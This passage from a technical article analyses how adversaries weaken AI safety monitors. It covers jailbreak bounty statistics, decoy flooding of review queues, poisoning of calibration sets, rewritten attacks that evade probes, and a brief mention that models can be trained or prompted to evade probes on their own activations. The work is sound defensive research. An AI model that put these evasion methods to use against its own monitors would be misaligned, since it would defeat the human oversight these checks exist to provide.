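The map from scores to probabilities also becomes wrong. With the invented bell curves from earlier sections, if rewriting lowers the average harmful score from 8 to 4, the correct slope falls from 0.8 to 0.6. A score of 11.5 then means a 25% probability of harm instead of 50%, and a score of 0 means 0.03% instead of 0.01%. Changing only the intercept would not fix the old map, because it overstates the risk at high scores and understates it at low ones.

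### One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

Cunningham and colleagues report that people made about 198,000 attempts to break Anthropic's production monitor, over an estimated 1,736 hours, and found one high-risk vulnerability. The ratio of 1 in 198,000 is the rate at which attempts uncovered high-risk vulnerabilities, not the probability that an attack succeeds.

The numerator leaves out most partial successes because it counts only high-risk vulnerabilities, which are attacks that get sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. An attack that got five such answers would not count, though it might still do harm.

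The attempts in the denominator are also not independent draws from the attacks the monitor will face. Most are steps in a search, in which red-teamers try many variations of an idea. Once the search succeeds, the attacker can reuse the result. If someone published an attack that always worked, the success rate among its users would be close to 100%, even if finding it had taken 198,000 attempts.

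One discovery in 198,000 attempts is very little data, even for estimating the rate of discovery. An earlier Anthropic system had five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. If attempts were independent, a system with the same rate would have a 48% chance of showing one or none in 198,000 attempts, so the result is weak evidence that the production system is harder to break than the earlier one.

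The hours are more useful because they indicate how much effort it takes to find an attack. The one vulnerability took 30 hours to discover, and participants could earn up to $35,000. Attackers with more skill or better tools may need less time. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier system, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

### Attackers who want false alarms

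The argument for trusting the FPR assumes that harmless traffic comes from people who are not trying to influence the monitor. An attacker can break this assumption by sending harmless exchanges that look harmful. Suppose the invented service's reviewers read the 300 exchanges a day that score above 7.6, of which 54 are harmful. An attacker who adds 300 harmless decoys a day above that score doubles the queue. If the reviewers still read 300, chosen at random, they find only 27 harmful exchanges on average.

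*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies systems that respond automatically to network attacks. It proves that an extra check before a disruptive response cannot increase false positives on normal traffic, but this is not guaranteed if someone manipulates the data.

The attacker's volume does limit the damage to the FPR. If attackers send a share ε of harmless traffic, the overall FPR is at most

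(1 − ε) × FPR + ε

where the FPR on the right is the rate for ordinary users. The 300 decoys are 0.03% of traffic, so they raise the overall FPR from about 0.025% to 0.055%. The TPR has no comparable protection, because attackers write nearly all the harmful traffic. Limiting how many alarms one account can add to the queue would make flooding more expensive, since the attacker would need many accounts.

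The false positive rate (FPR) is less dependable for agents that read outside data. In Gao's AgentDojo test, even the safe attempts contained an attacker's hidden instruction, which the agent had not carried out, so false alarms depended partly on what attackers wrote. Calibration and testing used the same kind of attack, so attackers adapting can't explain why the FPR exceeded its 10% budget.

### Contaminated calibration sets

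The same decoys can damage the next calibration. Reviewers would correctly label them harmless, and their scores would then help set the threshold. Suppose the operator samples 100,000 of the day's exchanges and sets the threshold at the 39th-highest harmless score, which certifies an FPR of 0.05%. The sample would include about 30 of the 300 decoys. If they all had very high scores, the threshold would be the ninth-highest harmless score from ordinary users, and the TPR would fall from 59% to about 43%. The FPR for ordinary users would stay within budget, so checking for false alarms would not reveal the problem.

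Lowering the threshold takes far more work, because the attacker would have to send about as many low-scoring exchanges as everyone else combined to double the false positive rate for ordinary users.

Conformal prediction gives each case a set of possible labels and guarantees how often the set includes the right one. *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (2024) derives upper and lower bounds on that rate when the calibration data contain outliers, and proposes a correction for classifiers. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) calibrates separately on several disjoint parts of the data and takes a majority vote, which limits the influence of any one part.

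An operator could do something similar with thresholds by dividing accounts into nine groups, setting a threshold on each group's harmless exchanges and using the median. An attacker with four accounts could corrupt at most four thresholds, so the median would stay within the range of the other five. However, each group has only about 11,000 exchanges, which requires a stricter threshold, so the TPR would be about 49% instead of 59% even without an attack.

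### Calibration can fail while detection holds

Attacks can make a classifier's probabilities inaccurate without making it worse at detection. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested language models that classify prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. On jailbreak prompts, the best of them had an F1 score (which combines precision and TPR) of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%.

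*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto et al., 2024) showed the same effect in image classifiers. Small changes to images raised one classifier's calibration error from 3.7% to 47% without changing any predicted labels. The paper points out that an attacker might do this to get the system shut down, because an operator may take it offline if calibration checks fail.

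Mistakes on rare cases barely affect the expected calibration error, so it can be low despite this problem. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads). One detector had a calibration error of 0.062 over all cases but 0.907 over the attacks alone.

The second figure looks worse than it is because it counts any probability below 100% for a real attack as an error. Even the perfectly calibrated map in the invented service would have an error of about 0.76 by that measure, since it gives harmful exchanges an average probability of 24%. An operator that wants to know how a monitor handles attacks should instead report the TPR for each kind of attack.

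### Reporting a range of probabilities

The operator does not know how many attackers will adapt, so it can calculate the probabilities under several assumptions and report the range. The table shows these probabilities for threshold A, assuming that the probe misses 10% of plain attacks and 42% of rewritten ones.

| Harmful exchanges that attackers rewrite | TPR | Precision | Chance that an unflagged exchange is harmful |
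|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.89% | 1 in 99,000 |
| Half | 74% | 0.73% | 1 in 38,000 |
| All | 58% | 0.58% | 1 in 24,000 |
| All, and every one escapes the probe | 0% | 0% | 1 in 9,900 |

The last row is the worst case for a base rate of 100 harmful exchanges a day and an FPR of 1%. In that case, an unflagged exchange is about as likely to be harmful as the average exchange, so the absence of a flag provides no reassurance. If attackers also sent ten times as many harmful exchanges, the probability that an unflagged exchange is harmful would be 1 in 990. The operator should therefore state the assumed base rate along with the range.

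Very low probabilities for individual scores are the least reliable. At a score of −8, which is typical of a harmless exchange, the invented map reports a probability of harm of 1 in 6 million. If attackers learned to make all 100 harmful exchanges score between −9 and −7, those exchanges would be mixed with about 177,000 harmless ones, and the true probability in that range would be about 1 in 1,800. Twenty days of random 5% audits that found no harm would put an upper limit of about 1 in 330,000 on the average probability of harm in unflagged traffic. An automated system should not treat any exchange as safer than that because of its score.

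### Red-team data, audits and second detectors

Calibrating on red-team data shows how the probe scores attacks that people have already tried. But a pooled TPR depends on the mix of attacks. Kramár and colleagues' selected probe would miss about 22% of attacks in an equal mix of known jailbreaks and rewritten attacks, a figure that doesn't match its miss rate on either kind alone. It is safer to plan around the lowest TPR for any important kind of attack, though new attacks may evade the probe even more often. Cunningham and colleagues recommend regular human red-teaming because developers who rely on synthetic tests can overfit to them.

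The operator could also lower the threshold to catch the attacks that red-teamers found, but this can cause many more false alarms. Suppose again that rewriting lowers the scores of harmful inputs by 4 on average in the invented service. The operator would have to lower the threshold from 6.7 to 2.7 to keep a TPR of 61%, and false alarms would rise from 500 to about 8,400 a day.

Adding red-team examples to the detector itself can weaken its detection of other attacks. In *Beyond AUROC*, adding examples resembling SAA to MTK's stored set raised detection of SAA on Vicuna from 1% to 100%, but lowered average detection of the other eleven families from 56% to 49%. On Mistral, the same change reduced detection of both SAA and the other families.

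Random audits of unflagged traffic don't require guessing how attackers behave, but they are slow. At a miss rate of 10%, the invented service's 5% sample would contain about two missed exchanges every four days. If the miss rate rose to 42%, the sample would contain about eight, enough to raise suspicion, but by then the probe would have missed roughly 170 harmful exchanges. *Available Guardrails* (2026) found a similar delay in a test on a different task. When the right answers changed for 2.5% of cases but the inputs looked the same, monitoring detected the change within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

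A second detector helps if it misses different attacks. In *Beyond AUROC*, a simple measure of text unpredictability caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models at a target FPR of 1%, while the linear probe caught none. The unpredictability measure's average TPR over all twelve families was only 9% to 17%, so it would be a poor monitor alone but a useful addition. Models can also be trained or prompted to evade probes on their own activations, which is another reason to include a detector that doesn't use activations.

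An attacker can look for inputs that escape both a probe and a second detector. Kramár and colleagues' selected probe missed 42.5% of rewritten attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%. If either one could raise an alarm and their misses were independent, 8.8% of attacks would escape both. The true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 20.7%, depending on how much the misses overlap, and attackers who test against both will push it up. The second detector must also run on some traffic that the first did not flag, or it cannot catch attacks that the first missed.

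### Certified calibration and robust conformal prediction

Some methods give mathematical guarantees against attackers, but only if the attacker can change the input by no more than a stated amount. Emde and colleagues start with an image classifier whose predicted label provably stays the same for all changes up to a size R. For each image i, they also have a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ on the classifier's confidence under such changes. The worst possible Brier score is then

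(1/N) Σ [cᵢ(1 − lᵢ)² + (1 − cᵢ)uᵢ²]

where cᵢ is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The attacker does the most damage by making correct predictions as unsure as possible and wrong ones as confident as possible. For example, if an attacker can lower the confidence of a correct prediction from 90% to 80%, its contribution rises from 0.01 to 0.04.

The worst calibration error is harder to find because changing a confidence can also move an image to another bin. Emde and colleagues approximate it with a numerical search. On a standard set of small images, the certified error for conventionally hardened models was 11% when R was 0.05 and 56% when R was 1. Training against attacks on calibration reduced the error at R = 1 from 56% to 47%, which is still too loose for most decisions.

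Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, certify each bin of a reliability diagram separately for medical image classifiers. Their limit on a bin's calibration error is

measured error + √(ln(2/α)/(2m)) + L·R

where m is the number of labelled cases in the bin, α is the permitted chance of error, and L is the fastest rate at which the confidence changes with the input. With α at 5%, the middle term is 19 percentage points for 50 cases, and reducing it to one point takes about 18,400 cases. That makes the method impractical for a monitor whose important probabilities are around 1%.

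The limit held in at least 90% of bins when the test images resembled the calibration images, but much less often when they did not. With one model, it held in 23% to 57% of bins on the shifted data. Fillioux and colleagues approximate L from the slope at each input and call their work an exploratory first step.

Robust conformal prediction offers a related guarantee, which *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) defines as keeping the promised coverage for every change to the input up to a size ε. The guarantee does not require an accurate model, but the calibration cases must still be exchangeable with the unaltered future cases, as *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) explains. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the general method as enlarging the prediction sets to allow for more uncertainty.

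For a monitor with two labels, a larger set often means that the monitor can't rule out either label, so a person has to review the case. In the invented service, if the operator knew that no attacker could lower a score by more than 4, it could protect its TPR by lowering the threshold by 4, but this would cause the 8,400 false alarms calculated above.

Such a limit is hard to justify for text. If an activation changes by a distance of at most R, a linear probe's score for that token changes by at most R times the length of the weight vector w. But attackers change words, and a rewritten request can have entirely different activations and the same meaning. A limit R large enough to cover every possible rewriting would probably force the monitor to flag almost everything.

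*Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) contrasts these methods with an online approach, in which the defender learns about attacks from past inputs. The online approach is closer to what an operator does when it audits its traffic and refits its calibration map, but the operator can learn only from attacks that have already happened.
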